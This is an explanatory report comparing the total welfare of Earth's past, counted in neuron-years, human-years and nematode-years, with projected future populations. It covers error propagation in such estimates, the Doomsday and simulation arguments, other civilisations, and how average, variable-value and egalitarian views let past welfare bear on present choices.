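Suppose that *n* copies of an experience are worth 1,000*n*/(*n* + 1,000) units. A thousand copies are then worth 500 units, and a million copies are worth only 999. But a million experiences split evenly among a thousand very different kinds are worth 500,000. On this view, a future with 10³⁰ nearly identical digital persons could be worth far less than a varied one of the same size.

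The same levelling off applies to suffering, so the billionth copy of a tortured mind would add almost nothing to how bad the world is. MacAskill admits some of the implications for very bad worlds are "hard to stomach". He thinks any view that stops tiny chances of enormous value from outweighing all other considerations will have similar problems.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* objects to this way of ranking futures. It draws on the philosopher Karl Popper's point that we can't know today what people will only discover tomorrow, so any ranking must assume what future people will learn and come to value. This is a good reason to distrust precise percentages, but a weaker reason to doubt that the best future could be far better than a typical one. MacAskill himself thinks we should act as if we have almost no idea what the best futures would look like.

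## How does the future compare with the past, scenario by scenario?

Past experience is estimated in neuron-years and the future in human lives, so comparing them requires a common unit. The inputs below are the published figures described earlier, but the conversions and comparisons are original to this report, with each step shown so readers can check it.

A human brain has about 8.6 × 10¹⁰ neurons, so each human-year contains that many neuron-years. Eukaryote Writes Blog gave a low and a high total for all of history, and dividing each by the neurons in one brain gives:

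1.08 × 10³² neuron-years ÷ 8.6 × 10¹⁰ = 1.3 × 10²¹ human-years

6.84 × 10³² neuron-years ÷ 8.6 × 10¹⁰ = 8 × 10²¹ human-years

The total welfare of Earth's history is equivalent to that of 1.3 × 10²¹ to 8 × 10²¹ human-years, or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ to 8 × 10¹⁹ lives of a century each. Dividing the human-years by the number of people alive at once gives the time a future population would need to match the past. For example, 2 × 10¹⁹ people spread across the Solar System would need between 60 and 400 years.

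The table also uses two other measures of the past. One counts only humans, who have lived about 2 × 10¹² years between them. The other gives every individual the same weight, so a year of a worm's life counts as much as a year of a person's. Nematodes dominate that total. *Soil nematode abundance and functional group composition at a global scale* (van den Hoogen, Geisen and colleagues) estimates from 6,759 soil samples that 4.4 × 10²⁰ nematodes live in the top 15 centimetres of the world's soils. If that many had been alive throughout the last 500 million years, they would have lived 2.2 × 10²⁹ years in total.

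Most of the future populations are Newberry's. The largest comes from Bostrom (2003), whose estimates of computing power imply 10²⁵ minds around each star.

| Future population | Alive at once | Time to match past humans | Time to match all animals, by neurons | Time to match nematodes, counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Earth | 1.1 × 10¹⁰ | 180 years | 110 to 720 billion years | 2 × 10¹⁹ years |
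| Digital persons on Earth | 1.4 × 10¹⁴ | 5 days | 9 to 57 million years | 1.6 × 10¹⁵ years |
| People across the Solar System | 2 × 10¹⁹ | 3 seconds | 60 to 400 years | 11 billion years |
| Digital persons on 1% of the Sun's light | 10²³ | Under a millisecond | 5 to 29 days | 2.2 million years |
| Bostrom's minds around one star | 10²⁵ | Microseconds | 1 to 7 hours | 22,000 years |

These times start when the population is at its full size. Reaching that size could take longer than matching the past's total welfare afterwards, because it would take roughly a thousand years of growth to use all the Sun's light.

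### Against past humans

Almost any long future contains more human experience than the human past. Eleven billion people would match the past total in 180 years, or in about 340 years using the higher figure of 3.7 trillion life-years.

That higher figure is probably an overestimate. *The scope of human experience* (Fabiano and Clare, 2023) gets it by multiplying PRB's 117 billion births by life expectancies from other sources. But PRB's count assumes very short lives, so multiplying it by longer ones overstates the years lived. With the short lives that PRB's own model implies, Fabiano and Clare get 2.5 trillion years. Both totals also include years that people alive today have yet to live.

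The future could be short even without a catastrophe. The economists Geruso and Spears (2023) calculate that if the whole world reached and kept the current US fertility rate, fewer than 30 billion more people would be born, compared with about 120 billion so far. About four-fifths of all human births would then already have happened. But if those 30 billion people lived 73 years each, about today's global average, they would live 2.2 trillion years in total, roughly as many as everyone in the past.

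A constant population of 11 billion requires birth rates to recover. The United Nations' *WPP2024 Key Messages* (2024) projects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. *Long-term population projections* (Spears, Vyas and colleagues, 2024) shows that any stable population after the peak would depend on when fertility starts to rise back towards replacement level, the rate at which each generation replaces itself. Using 10.3 billion instead of 11 billion would lengthen the times in the top row by only 7 percent, but a population that never stabilised might barely match even the total welfare of past humans.

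### Against all past animals

If welfare is weighted by neuron count, a human future confined to Earth would contain far less total welfare than the lives of past animals. Eleven billion people would need at least 110 billion years to match the animal total, but the Sun will leave its stable phase in about 5 billion years.

Earth will become hard to live on well before then. As the Sun brightens, weathering rocks may remove so much carbon dioxide from the air that plants starve. Otherwise, the heat will eventually kill them. Haqq-Misra and Wolf (2026), in *Maximum Lifetime of the Vegetative Biosphere*, modelled both cases in three dimensions and found that plants could last another 1.35 to 1.87 billion years. Even if the population stayed at 11 billion until the end of that range, the total would be only 2 × 10¹⁹ human-years, less than 2 percent of the low estimate for the past.

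A much more crowded Earth could match the past within 1.87 billion years, but it would have to support between 670 billion and 4.3 trillion people throughout. Newberry notes that some published estimates of how many people Earth could support reach hundreds or thousands of billions, though most are far lower.

People could also try to keep Earth habitable for longer. Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, proposes blocking out the Sun with a giant shade and lighting Earth with fusion power from the gas giants, which hold enough fuel to replace Earth's sunlight for 9.1 quadrillion years. With 11 billion people, that would give about 10²⁶ human-years, more than ten thousand times the past. Nobody would have to leave Earth, but the plan needs reactors floating in Jupiter's atmosphere and lasers beaming light across the Solar System. It's therefore an exception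 only for populations that stay on Earth while their civilisation operates in space.

Digital persons on Earth could have as much experience as the past without any of this if they lasted for 9 to 57 million years. Over the million years that Newberry assumes, they would have 2 to 11 percent as much, and over a billion years about 18 to 110 times as much.

Space settlement changes the comparison much more. The Solar System's population in the table is two billion times Earth's, which cuts the time needed to match the past from hundreds of billions of years to at most a few centuries. The future can exceed the past on this measure without settling other stars.

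### How likely would a large future have to be?

A large future can also match the past in expectation if it is unlikely to happen. The break-even probability is the chance at which its expected amount of experience equals the past's:

break-even probability = past human-years ÷ future human-years

Newberry's Solar System scenario has 2 × 10¹⁹ people for 2.5 billion years, or 5 × 10²⁸ human-years. This gives a break-even probability of 2.5 to 16 in 100 million. Newberry rounds the total up to 10²⁷ century-long lives, twice the product of his inputs. Using his rounded figure would halve the probability to about 1 to 8 in 100 million.

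Even his very sceptical reader gives Solar System settlement a 1 in 10,000 chance, which is far above this threshold. For that reader, the expected amount of experience from the scenario is between 600 and 4,000 times the amount in the past. But the reader should think it very likely that the future will contain less experience than the past.

The break-even probability is higher for a digital population on Earth, at between 0.9 and 5.7 percent if the population would last a billion years. If it would last only a million years, its total welfare would fall short of the past's even if that future were certain. With 10²³ digital persons around the Sun for 2.5 billion years, the break-even probability falls to between 5 and 32 in a trillion.

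These calculations treat each scenario separately. Someone who gives several large futures some chance should add up their expected totals, so no single future has to reach its own threshold.

### Counting every animal equally

If each nematode counts as much as a person, the Solar System scenario no longer outweighs the past. Its 5 × 10²⁸ human-years are less than a quarter of the 2.2 × 10²⁹ years that nematodes have lived. (Rounding the nematode total to 10²⁹ makes the two look roughly equal.) People across the Solar System would need 11 billion years to match that total, more than twice the Sun's remaining stable life, so this scenario would fall short even if it were certain to happen.

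Digital persons around the Sun would take 2.2 million years to match the total welfare of Earth's history. If they lasted 2.5 billion years, a chance of about 1 in 1,100 of this future would be enough for its expected welfare to equal that total. Harry's artificially lit Earth would last for quadrillions of years but have less than a thousandth of the nematodes' total welfare.

Few people would give a worm the same weight as a person, but a less extreme weight can still make a large difference. If experience grows with the square root of the number of neurons, a person counts for about 17,000 nematodes, rather than the 280 million given by weighting by neuron count. Past nematodes then add up to 1.3 × 10²⁵ human-years, which people across the Solar System would take 650,000 years to match. That is thousands of times longer than when weighting by neuron count, but well within the life of the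 Sun.

### Which errors cancel?

An error cancels when it changes both sides of a ratio by the same factor. If past and future are both measured in operations, errors in estimating how much computation a human brain needs cancel in this way. Cotra estimates that all past nervous systems performed 10⁴¹ operations. Bostrom's computer performs 10⁴² operations per second, so it would match the past in a tenth of a second, whether a human brain needs 10¹⁵ operations per second or 10¹⁷. The lower requirement would mean a hundred times as many future minds, but it would also make past computation equivalent to a hundred times as many human-years.

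Errors in the number of neurons in a human brain cancel only partly. The usual figure of 86 billion comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, shows that such a small sample is compatible with an average between 73 and 99 billion. A later study of five women's brains, using the same method, suggests 61 to 73 billion. At 61 billion, the past would equal about 40 percent more human-years, and every time in the neuron column would be 40 percent longer. At 99 billion, the times would be 13 percent shorter.

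Goriely suggests that comparisons between species may still hold if the counts share the same bias. If a method misses a tenth of the neurons in both fish and people, the ratio between the two counts doesn't change. But the nematode species used in the estimate has exactly 302 neurons, so any error in the human count would carry over in full to the ratio between humans and nematodes.

Some errors affect how each future compares with the past but not how the two futures compare with each other. If Earth could support 22 billion people, for example, Newberry's method would double the Solar System's population too. Each future would then take half as long to match the past, and the ratio between the two times would stay the same.

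The same would be true of the power each digital person needs if every estimate used the same figure, but Newberry assumes 12 watts for his estimate of 140 trillion digital persons on Earth and 20 watts for his Solar System estimate. At 20 watts, Earth could support about 85 trillion, and matching the past would take 15 to 94 million years.

A mistake about whether digital minds can feel would affect only the future side of the comparison. If they can't, all the digital rows disappear and the past stays the same size. Errors in how long animals have existed, or in how experience grows with neuron count, also affect the comparison in full, because most past experience belonged to animals very different from the people in these futures.

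### If average welfare differs

The matching times so far compare amounts of experience, not how good or bad it was. If the past was bad overall and the future is good, the time needed to make up for the past is:

matching time × (average badness of the past ÷ average goodness of the future)

Both averages are per human-year, on a scale where a typical good human year is +1. The table applies this to the neuron-weighted past.

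| Average past welfare | Average future welfare | People on Earth | People across the Solar System |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | +1 | 110 to 720 billion years | 60 to 400 years |
| −1 | +0.2 | 570 billion to 3.6 trillion years | 310 to 2,000 years |
| −0.01 | +1 | 1.1 to 7.2 billion years | 8 months to 4 years |
| −0.01 | +100 | 11 to 72 million years | 2 to 15 days |

If the past was only slightly bad, with an average welfare of −0.01, even people who never leave Earth might just make up for Kahane's deficit before the plants die. The low estimate for the past would require 1.1 billion good years. At the same average, people across the Solar System could outweigh the suffering of equally weighted nematodes in about 110 million years, although they could never match the amount of nematode experience.

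Bostrom assumes that future lives would be worth living, because people commonly think that most lives already are, and a civilisation able to settle the stars could probably provide at least the minimum conditions for a good life. He also suggests that advanced technology could turn resources into more well-being by expanding people's minds and extending their lives. The +100 in the bottom row is an arbitrary number chosen to illustrate this.

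Break-even probabilities change by the same factor as the times. If the past averages −0.01 and the future +1, the break-even probability for the Solar System falls to 2.5 to 16 in 10 billion. If the past averages −1 and the future +0.2, it rises to 1.3 to 8 in 10 million.

If average future welfare is zero, no population can make up for a bad past, however long it lasts. If the average is negative, a larger future makes the total worse. If past experience was good on average, and the lives of people across the Solar System were as bad as past experience was good, they would cancel all the good in Earth's history within 60 to 400 years.

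## How far can the estimates be trusted?

Estimates of future lives multiply several guesses, such as how many stars people will reach, how many minds each star will support, and how long those minds will last. Even if every guess is reasonable, the product can be wrong by an enormous factor, and its average can be far higher than any likely outcome.

### How errors grow

Suppose an estimate multiplies five factors, and each guess could easily be a hundred times too high or too low. More precisely, each has a standard deviation (a measure of typical error) of two orders of magnitude. Multiplying factors means adding their orders of magnitude, and when errors are independent, their variances (the squares of the standard deviations) add up:

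variance = 5 × 2² = 20

standard deviation = √20 ≈ 4.5 orders of magnitude

The product could therefore easily be 30,000 times too high or too low. If the errors all went the same way, perhaps because people who are optimistic about one factor are optimistic about the rest, the standard deviation would rise to 5 × 2 = 10 orders of magnitude.

The average is even more sensitive. If a number is equally likely to be 100 or 1/100, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale is 1, but the average is about 50. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) points out that products of many independent factors tend towards a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm follows a bell curve. Half of the outcomes fall below the median, but some of the others are vastly larger and pull the average up.

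To find the average, let *s* be the standard deviation in natural logarithms. An outcome *x* units above the median is eˣ times as large as the median, and its probability is proportional to e^(−x²/2s²). Multiplying the two gives its contribution to the average:

e^(x − x²/2s²) = e^(s²/2) × e^(−(x − s²)²/2s²)

The last term is the same bell curve as before, moved so that its centre is at s² instead of 0. It covers the same total area, so the average is e^(s²/2) times the median. One order of magnitude is 2.303 natural-log units, so here s² = 20 × 2.303² ≈ 106, and

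average ÷ median = e^(106/2) = e⁵³ ≈ 10²³

Half of the average comes from outcomes above the centre of the moved curve. These outcomes are at least 46 orders of magnitude above the median and together have a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10²⁴.

Physical limits rule out many of these outcomes. If the median future had 10²⁰ lives, the average would be 10⁴³, and half of that average would come from futures with more than 10⁶⁶ lives. The usable matter in the affectable universe could support only about 10⁵⁷ lives at 20 watts each. Leaving out futures above that limit lowers the average to about 10⁴¹, still 21 orders of magnitude above the median.

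A simpler distribution has the same problem. Suppose someone gives a 1 percent chance to each order of magnitude from 10 lives to 10¹⁰⁰. The median is about 10⁵⁰, but the average is

0.01 × (10 + 100 + … + 10¹⁰⁰) ≈ 10⁹⁸

This average depends far more on the choice of a maximum than on how carefully the smaller scenarios are estimated. The largest scenario supplies 90 percent of the average, and the smallest 98 together supply 1 percent. If everything above 10⁵⁷ lives is impossible, the average falls to about 10⁵⁵.

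### Spreading probability evenly

Newberry mostly spreads probability evenly between two guessed bounds rather than using lognormal distributions. For example, he assumes a civilisation across the Solar System would last between one million and five billion years.

Treating every lifespan between one million and five billion years as equally likely implies a 99.8 percent chance that the civilisation lasts more than ten million years, so the assumption is less neutral than it may look. Lowering the minimum from a million years to one year would still leave the average at about 2.5 billion years, because the average is about half the upper bound when the lower bound is so much smaller.

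Someone unsure of the order of magnitude might instead give each one the same probability, which makes the median duration about 70 million years and the average about 590 million. Newberry's bounds for the number of galaxies are about 80, the number in our Local Group, and 20 billion, the number in the affectable universe. Spreading probability evenly between those bounds gives an average of 10 billion galaxies, while spreading it evenly over orders of magnitude gives an average of one billion and a median of 1.3 million.

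Newberry mentions a third option, treating all expansion speeds as equally likely. Because the reachable volume grows with the cube of speed, this makes the average a quarter of the maximum, or five billion galaxies. None of these choices is obviously right. The choice changes the average by a factor of ten at most, since every average depends mainly on the upper bound, but it changes the estimate for a typical future by a factor of thousands.

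### Checking the published arithmetic

Some of the published figures also disagree with their own inputs. The table lists the main cases.

| Figure | As published | From the stated inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Newberry: expected lives for a very sceptical reader | 10²⁸ | 10²³ |
| Newberry: people across the Milky Way at once | 10²⁵ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Newberry: duration in the affectable universe | 50 trillion years (text), 1 trillion (table) | 2.5 trillion years |
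| Newberry: galaxies reached | 4 billion and 8 billion | 10 billion |
| Eukaryote Writes Blog: human neuron-years so far | 2.3 × 10²² | 2.8 × 10²³ |
| Eukaryote Writes Blog: neurons alive today | 3 × 10²³ to 10²⁴ (summary), 10²⁴ to 3 × 10²⁴ (full report) | 2.3 × 10²³ to 1.1 × 10²⁴ |

Digital people add only 0.1 percent to the sceptical reader's estimate of 10²³ lives, because they get a trillionth of the resources and use them only a billion times as efficiently as biological people would. The published estimate of 10²⁸ cannot be right, because it is ten times what this reader would expect even if settling the Solar System were certain.

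If past animals are weighted by their number of neurons, this mistake doesn't change which total is larger, because even the corrected figure is far above the past total. It does matter if every worm counts as much as a person. The past total is then 2.2 × 10²⁹ years, which is less than the published figure but about 20,000 times the corrected one.

The Milky Way figure, by contrast, is too low. Correcting it raises the biological total for the affectable universe from 10⁴⁵ lives to about 10⁵⁰, which matters most to people who doubt that digital minds can feel. It also makes Newberry's overall estimate of 10³⁰ lives look even more cautious, since expecting so few would mean putting the chance of settling the Milky Way at no more than about 1 in 50 billion.

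The inconsistent durations and galaxy counts change the results by a factor of 20 at most. Newberry's text also gives the sunlight reaching Earth as 1,730 terawatts and then takes 1 percent of it, although 1,730 terawatts is already about 1 percent of the true figure. His footnote uses the right number, so the error doesn't affect his estimate of 140 trillion digital persons on Earth.

Eukaryote Writes Blog multiplies 107 billion people by 30 years each. At 86 billion neurons per person, that gives 2.8 × 10²³ human neuron-years, twelve times the published figure. This discrepancy doesn't affect the overall total, because humans are such a small part of it. The disagreement about how many neurons are alive today is more serious. If the highest figure, 3 × 10²⁴, were right and had stayed constant for 470 million years, the total for the past would be 1.4 × 10³³ neuron-years, twice the published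 upper estimate. People across the Solar System would still match that total in about 800 years.

### The Doomsday Argument

Even a correctly calculated estimate may be far too high if certain arguments about probability are right. If 10³⁰ people will eventually live, everyone alive today is among the very first. According to the Doomsday Argument, being this early would be so unlikely that we should expect far fewer people to ever live.

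Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, works through a small case. About 60 billion people have been born so far (a lower count than PRB's), and the final total will be either 200 billion or 200 trillion. According to the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random person from everyone who will ever live. Your chance of having any particular early place in the order of births is then a thousand times lower if the total is 200 trillion. Someone who started with a 10 percent probability of the smaller total should end up with

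0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001) ≈ 0.99

The same update lowers the expected total much more when one of the possible futures is astronomically large. Suppose the total is equally likely to be 200 billion or 10³⁰, which makes the expected total 5 × 10²⁹. After the update, the larger future has a probability of 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, and the expected total is 400 billion. Increasing the larger future's population would not raise this expected total, because its probability would fall by the same factor.

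Olum replies with the self-indication assumption, that your existence is evidence that many people exist. In his example, God tosses a coin and creates ten people in numbered rooms if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption alone, you should be 99 percent sure of heads. But on Olum's view, you should have been 99 percent sure of tails before you saw your room number, because a thousand possible people could have been you instead of ten. Seeing the number brings you back to 50 percent. In the same way, the extra chance of existing in a long-lived species exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument.

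Olum also thinks the Doomsday Argument has absurd consequences. If a gambler plans to spend any winnings on space colonies, which would greatly increase the number of future people, the argument implies that fair dice are less likely than usual to fall in her favour.

The self-indication assumption also has an awkward consequence, the presumptuous philosopher problem. People who rely on the assumption strongly prefer theories in which the universe is full of observers, whatever the physical evidence. *Is Many Likelier than Few?* rejects the assumption and concludes that opponents of the Doomsday Argument need a different reply.

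Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) try to avoid the presumptuous conclusion in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*. They multiply the chance that someone with your exact memories exists by the chance that you would be that person out of everyone. In their example, Alice was born in Wales, and the only other country is the United States. A larger Welsh population makes it more likely that one of them is Alice, but a larger total population makes it less likely that a random person is her. Her evidence therefore favours a large Welsh share of the population, but by itself it is not evidence about the total.

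If we replace the Welsh with everyone born so far, the same formula gives more weight to futures in which those people are a large share of everyone, much as the Doomsday Argument does. It also affects estimates of the past. Brewer and colleagues say that being a conscious human is weak evidence that humans are a large proportion of conscious beings. Anyone who uses this reasoning to lower their estimate of the future population therefore has some reason to doubt that 10³⁰ nematodes were conscious.

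*Apocalypse Now?* (Simpson 2016) gives a version of the Doomsday Argument that the self-indication assumption doesn't cancel. It averages over the ways observers might be distributed in space, and implies a risk of global catastrophe of about 0.2 percent a year over the coming century, or 18 percent in total. Ord's estimate for existential catastrophe, which he reached independently of this argument, is close to that, at around 17 percent. A risk of that size would barely reduce the expected number of future lives unless it continued for many centuries.

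Another version, by the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott, uses time instead of birth order. If we are observing our species, now 200,000 years old, at a random moment in its total lifespan, there is a 95 percent chance that it will last between 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. This limits future welfare much less, since people across the Solar System would need only a few centuries to match all past animals by neuron count.

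Newberry offers two further replies, neither of which seems strong. One is that the simplest version of the Doomsday Argument implies an infinite average number of people. In that version, the chance that the final total exceeds *k* times the number of people so far is 1/*k*. The average is infinite if the total has no limit, but each tenfold increase in the limit raises the average by only about 2.3 times the number of people so far. With a limit of 10⁵⁴, the average is about 10¹³ people.

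His other reply is that the argument only sets a prior, meaning a starting probability that other evidence can change. But the starting probabilities in Olum's calculation already include the other evidence, and the order of births then changes them.

The better reason not to abandon the large estimates is that nobody knows which assumption is right. If someone is 90 percent sure that the Doomsday Argument works and averages over the two possibilities, they still keep a tenth of the original expected value. However, this relies on the same feature of averages that made the estimates suspicious.

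### Simulated Earths

A civilisation with enormous computers could simulate planets like ours, and the people in those simulations might be unable to tell they were simulated. If there are many more simulated people than real ones, we are probably simulated. In that case our future would probably be short, since most simulations would end long before anyone settled the galaxy. Harris, summarising a paper by Teruji Thomas in *Summary: Simulation expectation*, points out that this argument can be no stronger than our belief that simulated people outnumber real ones.

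Center on Long-Term Risk's *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) works out what this would mean for the value of trying to improve the far future instead of the present. If you have many simulated copies, then whatever you decide, they decide too. A good deed in the present helps someone in every simulation, while an attempt to improve the far future only works on the real Earth. A larger future contains more computers, which can run more simulations, so the two effects grow together. The ratio of far-future value to near-term value comes out as

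T × D ÷ (E/N + F)

E is the amount of experience on Earth over the next century or two, and N is the amount in an average civilisation's future. F is the share of future experience that occurs in simulations of planets about to settle space. T measures how much more intense and controllable future experience would be, and D discounts future experience because the far future is harder to influence.

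If there are no simulations, F is zero. The far future then matters 10³¹ times as much as the near term, assuming N is 10³⁰ times E, T is 10,000 and D is 0.001. If even a millionth of future experience belongs to such simulations, the ratio falls to 10 million, and making the future larger no longer raises it.

All of these inputs are guesses. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers values of F from nearly 1 to less than 10⁻¹⁵, which would give a ratio from 10 to more than 10¹⁶. But the argument doesn't require much confidence that we are simulated. A 1 percent chance that F is around a millionth would raise the ratio about a hundredfold, to a billion, still far below 10³¹.

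One objection is that simulations might run long enough to have far futures of their own. But long simulations take a lot of computing power, so there would probably be many more short ones, just as most processes on today's computers finish quickly. A civilisation also can't simulate more experience than its computers can support, so the simulated far futures probably contain less experience in total than the real ones.

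The simulation argument has less effect on the comparison between the future and the past. A simulation of only the period around the present would leave out both Cambrian sea life and the future settlement of other galaxies, so both totals would be smaller. If Earth's long past is real, we are not in such a simulation, and the estimates for the future are unchanged.

### Other civilisations

The economist Robin Hanson calls civilisations "grabby" if they expand quickly and visibly change the places they take over. If grabby civilisations are common and humanity died out, they would use many of the galaxies that humans would otherwise have used. Human survival would therefore add less value to the universe than the full estimate implies.

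Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that others would use the same resources, and that they would achieve half as much value with them. Human extinction would then lose 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 75 percent of the value it would lose in an otherwise empty universe. For the loss to shrink by a factor of 1,000, the chance that others would replace us and do just as well would have to be at least 99.9 percent.

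Nobody can be that certain. Sandberg and colleagues estimate the chance that we are alone in the observable universe at 39 to 85 percent, depending on how they interpret our failure to see anyone else. The affectable universe has less than a twentieth as many galaxies, so the chance that nobody else is there now should be higher. Civilisations that evolve later could also compete with us, but there may be few of them if life is rare enough to explain why we see nobody.

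Sandberg and colleagues find that our failure to detect other civilisations is only weak evidence that civilisations soon destroy themselves. Depending on the kind of search, finding nobody lowers their median estimate of the fraction of suitable planets where life begins by a factor of between 7 and 10³⁷, but lowers their median estimate of how long detectable civilisations last by a factor of two at most. The first estimate changes more because the origin of life is much more uncertain than the other factors.

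### Using full distributions

The same work shows how to handle a product of uncertain factors. Researchers usually estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets. Most use a single best guess for each factor.

In a simplified example, the chance that a star has a civilisation is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint of 0.1 for every factor gives a chance of one in a billion per star, or an expected 100 civilisations among 100 billion stars. The chance of an empty galaxy then seems to be about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But drawing each factor at random from its range gives an empty galaxy 21 percent of the time, because it is not that unusual for several factors to be low at once.

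The average number of civilisations is 100 whether the model uses single estimates or full distributions, although the median with full distributions is only about 9. In the realistic version of the model, the average is 27 million civilisations per galaxy and the median is 0.32. Full distributions therefore correct false confidence about what will happen, but the average depends just as much on the extremes. If an estimate of future lives includes both the average and the median, readers can at least tell whether a large number describes a likely future or a remote possibility.

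The distributions also need to be wide enough. Published estimates from the Drake equation span 11 orders of magnitude. When Sandberg and colleagues randomly recombined the values that different researchers had used for each factor, the low end alone spanned more than 30 orders of magnitude. The spread of published totals can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty, and few people have even published estimates of future lives.

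The average of a very uncertain quantity also depends on its upper limit. In the model, the rate at which life begins has a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. A lognormal distribution that wide has an average nearly 2,900 orders of magnitude above its median. This causes no trouble because the fraction of planets with life can't exceed 1. The number of future lives is also limited, but the limit is so high that it does much less to hold down the average.

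### Shrinking surprising estimates

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that rough estimates deserve less weight than solid ones. A restaurant with three perfect reviews is probably not better than one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars. A beer-rating website he discusses adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to every beer. With that formula, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

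The same idea works for estimates of how much good an action does. Suppose past experience suggests that actions have a value of about 0, with a standard deviation of 1. Someone then estimates the value of a new action at *X*, but the estimate is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of *X*. Weighting each by the inverse of its variance gives

(0 × 1 + X × 1/X²) ÷ (1 + 1/X²) = X/(X² + 1)

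A claimed value of 10 shrinks to about 0.1, and one of 1,000 shrinks to 0.001. Karnofsky thinks people often believe they are being cautious when they only multiply an extraordinary estimate by a small probability, such as 0.01 percent, even though this barely adjusts it.

Shrinkage also helps with the optimiser's curse, which Luke Muehlhauser explains in *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*. If you compare many options and choose the one with the highest estimate, it will usually be worth less than estimated, even if the estimates are unbiased. For example, if ten options are all worth 0 and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. Coverage Critic's *the optimizers curse wrong way reductions* (2019) observes that informal comparisons involve the same kind of uncertainty and selection, so comparing options without a formula doesn't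 avoid the problem.

The result depends on the prior, though, and there is no track record of civilisations to base one on. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, Ord agreed that estimates need adjusting, but said that a normal or lognormal distribution was wrong for extreme cases. A distribution with a thicker tail shrinks large estimates much less.

Even when the median shrinks, the average can remain very high. Suppose your prior for the number of future lives is centred on 10¹⁴, with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, and you then see an estimate of 10⁵⁴ with a standard deviation of ten orders of magnitude. On a logarithmic scale, the estimate gets about 8 percent of the weight, so the median becomes roughly 10¹⁷. But the standard deviation is still nearly three orders of magnitude, which puts the average at around 10²⁷.

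### Using a range of probabilities

Sometimes there seems to be no good reason to choose one probability over another, such as 1 in 10 over 1 in 10,000 for the chance of settling the Solar System. One can then keep every probability that seems reasonable and calculate the options' expected values under each. By this method, one option is better than another only if it has the higher expected value under all of them.

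The conclusion that the future outweighs the experience of past animals is fairly robust to uncertainty about probabilities. If the reasonable probabilities of Newberry's Solar System future run from 1 in a million to 1 in 10, its expected amount of experience, weighted by neurons, is between 6 times and 4 million times that of the past. Someone who thought that 1 in 10 billion was also reasonable could no longer say which was larger in expectation.

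Comparing actions this way is much harder. A project to make advanced AI safer might prevent a catastrophe, but it might also speed up a dangerous race. If reasonable estimates of its effect on the chance of a future with 10³⁰ good lives run from −0.001 to +0.002 percentage points, the expected effect is anywhere from a loss of 10²⁵ lives to a gain of 2 × 10²⁵. A larger future would multiply both ends of this range, so we still couldn't tell whether the project was a good idea.

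Nobody can list all the ways such a project might backfire, and the ones that come to mind may not be representative of the rest. Breaking the future into more detailed scenarios doesn't entirely solve this, since each scenario still contains possibilities that nobody has thought of.

Critics of this approach can reply that being unable to tell which option is better doesn't make the options incomparable. If two stones feel equally heavy in your hands, one may still be heavier, and you could weigh them to find out. People also have to choose a range of reasonable probabilities, which can be as arbitrary as choosing a single number. If the range includes very pessimistic estimates for every project, no project will ever come out ahead. Leaving those estimates out may also determine the answer.

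## Does the welfare of the past bear on what should be done now?

On the total view, the past adds the same amount to every option, so it can't change which one is best. If someone can add either 10 or 20 units of welfare to the future, adding 20 is better by 10 units whether Earth's history adds up to −1,000 or +1,000. Comparing the future with the past can then inform judgements about history, but not choices. (Past events can still be evidence about what will happen next.)

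Philosophers call a view separable if beings unaffected by a choice never change how the options rank. Critical-level and prioritarian views are separable too, because they give each life a value that doesn't depend on other lives and then add up the values. On several other views, past welfare can affect how the options rank.

### Views on which the past matters

The average view is the simplest of these:

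value = total welfare of everyone who ever lives ÷ number who ever live

The philosopher McMahan gave an example in 1981 in which counting past people reverses a choice. There are 10,000 people alive, all with welfare 1, and we can add either 100,000 people with welfare 5 or 1,000 people with welfare 50. If only the living and the new people count, the smaller group is better:

100,000 people at 5: (10,000 + 500,000) ÷ 110,000 = 4.64

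1,000 people at 50: (10,000 + 50,000) ÷ 11,000 = 5.45

Now include a million people from the recent past, who also had welfare 1:

100,000 people at 5: (1,010,000 + 500,000) ÷ 1,110,000 = 1.36

1,000 people at 50: (1,010,000 + 50,000) ÷ 1,011,000 = 1.05

A thousand very happy people can greatly raise the average welfare of a small population, but they barely change the average if there are a million others. Someone who discovered records of a million people they had never heard of would have to change their mind about how much the thousand matter to the average.

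On variable value views, the value of a world is its average welfare multiplied by a function of its population that levels off at a ceiling, so extra lives add less and less value. If that function is *n*/(*n* + 10¹²), adding a second billion people with the same welfare as the first nearly doubles the value of the world, much as it would on the total view. But if 5 × 10²⁰ animals have already lived, the function is almost at its ceiling, and new people can add much value only by raising the average.

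Some egalitarian views subtract a penalty for inequality from total welfare. In one version that Tarsney and Thomas discuss, the penalty is the average gap in welfare between two randomly chosen beings, multiplied by the number of beings and by a constant, set here at 0.25. Suppose a vast number of past animals all had welfare 0. A new life at +1 then adds 1 unit of welfare and 0.5 units of penalty, so it counts as +0.5, while a new life at −1 counts as −1.5. If the past animals had all had welfare +1, these lives would count as +1 and −2. Now suppose the future is much smaller than the past, with 30 percent of its lives at −1 and the rest at +1. That future would make the world worse if the past animals had welfare 0, but better if they had welfare +1.

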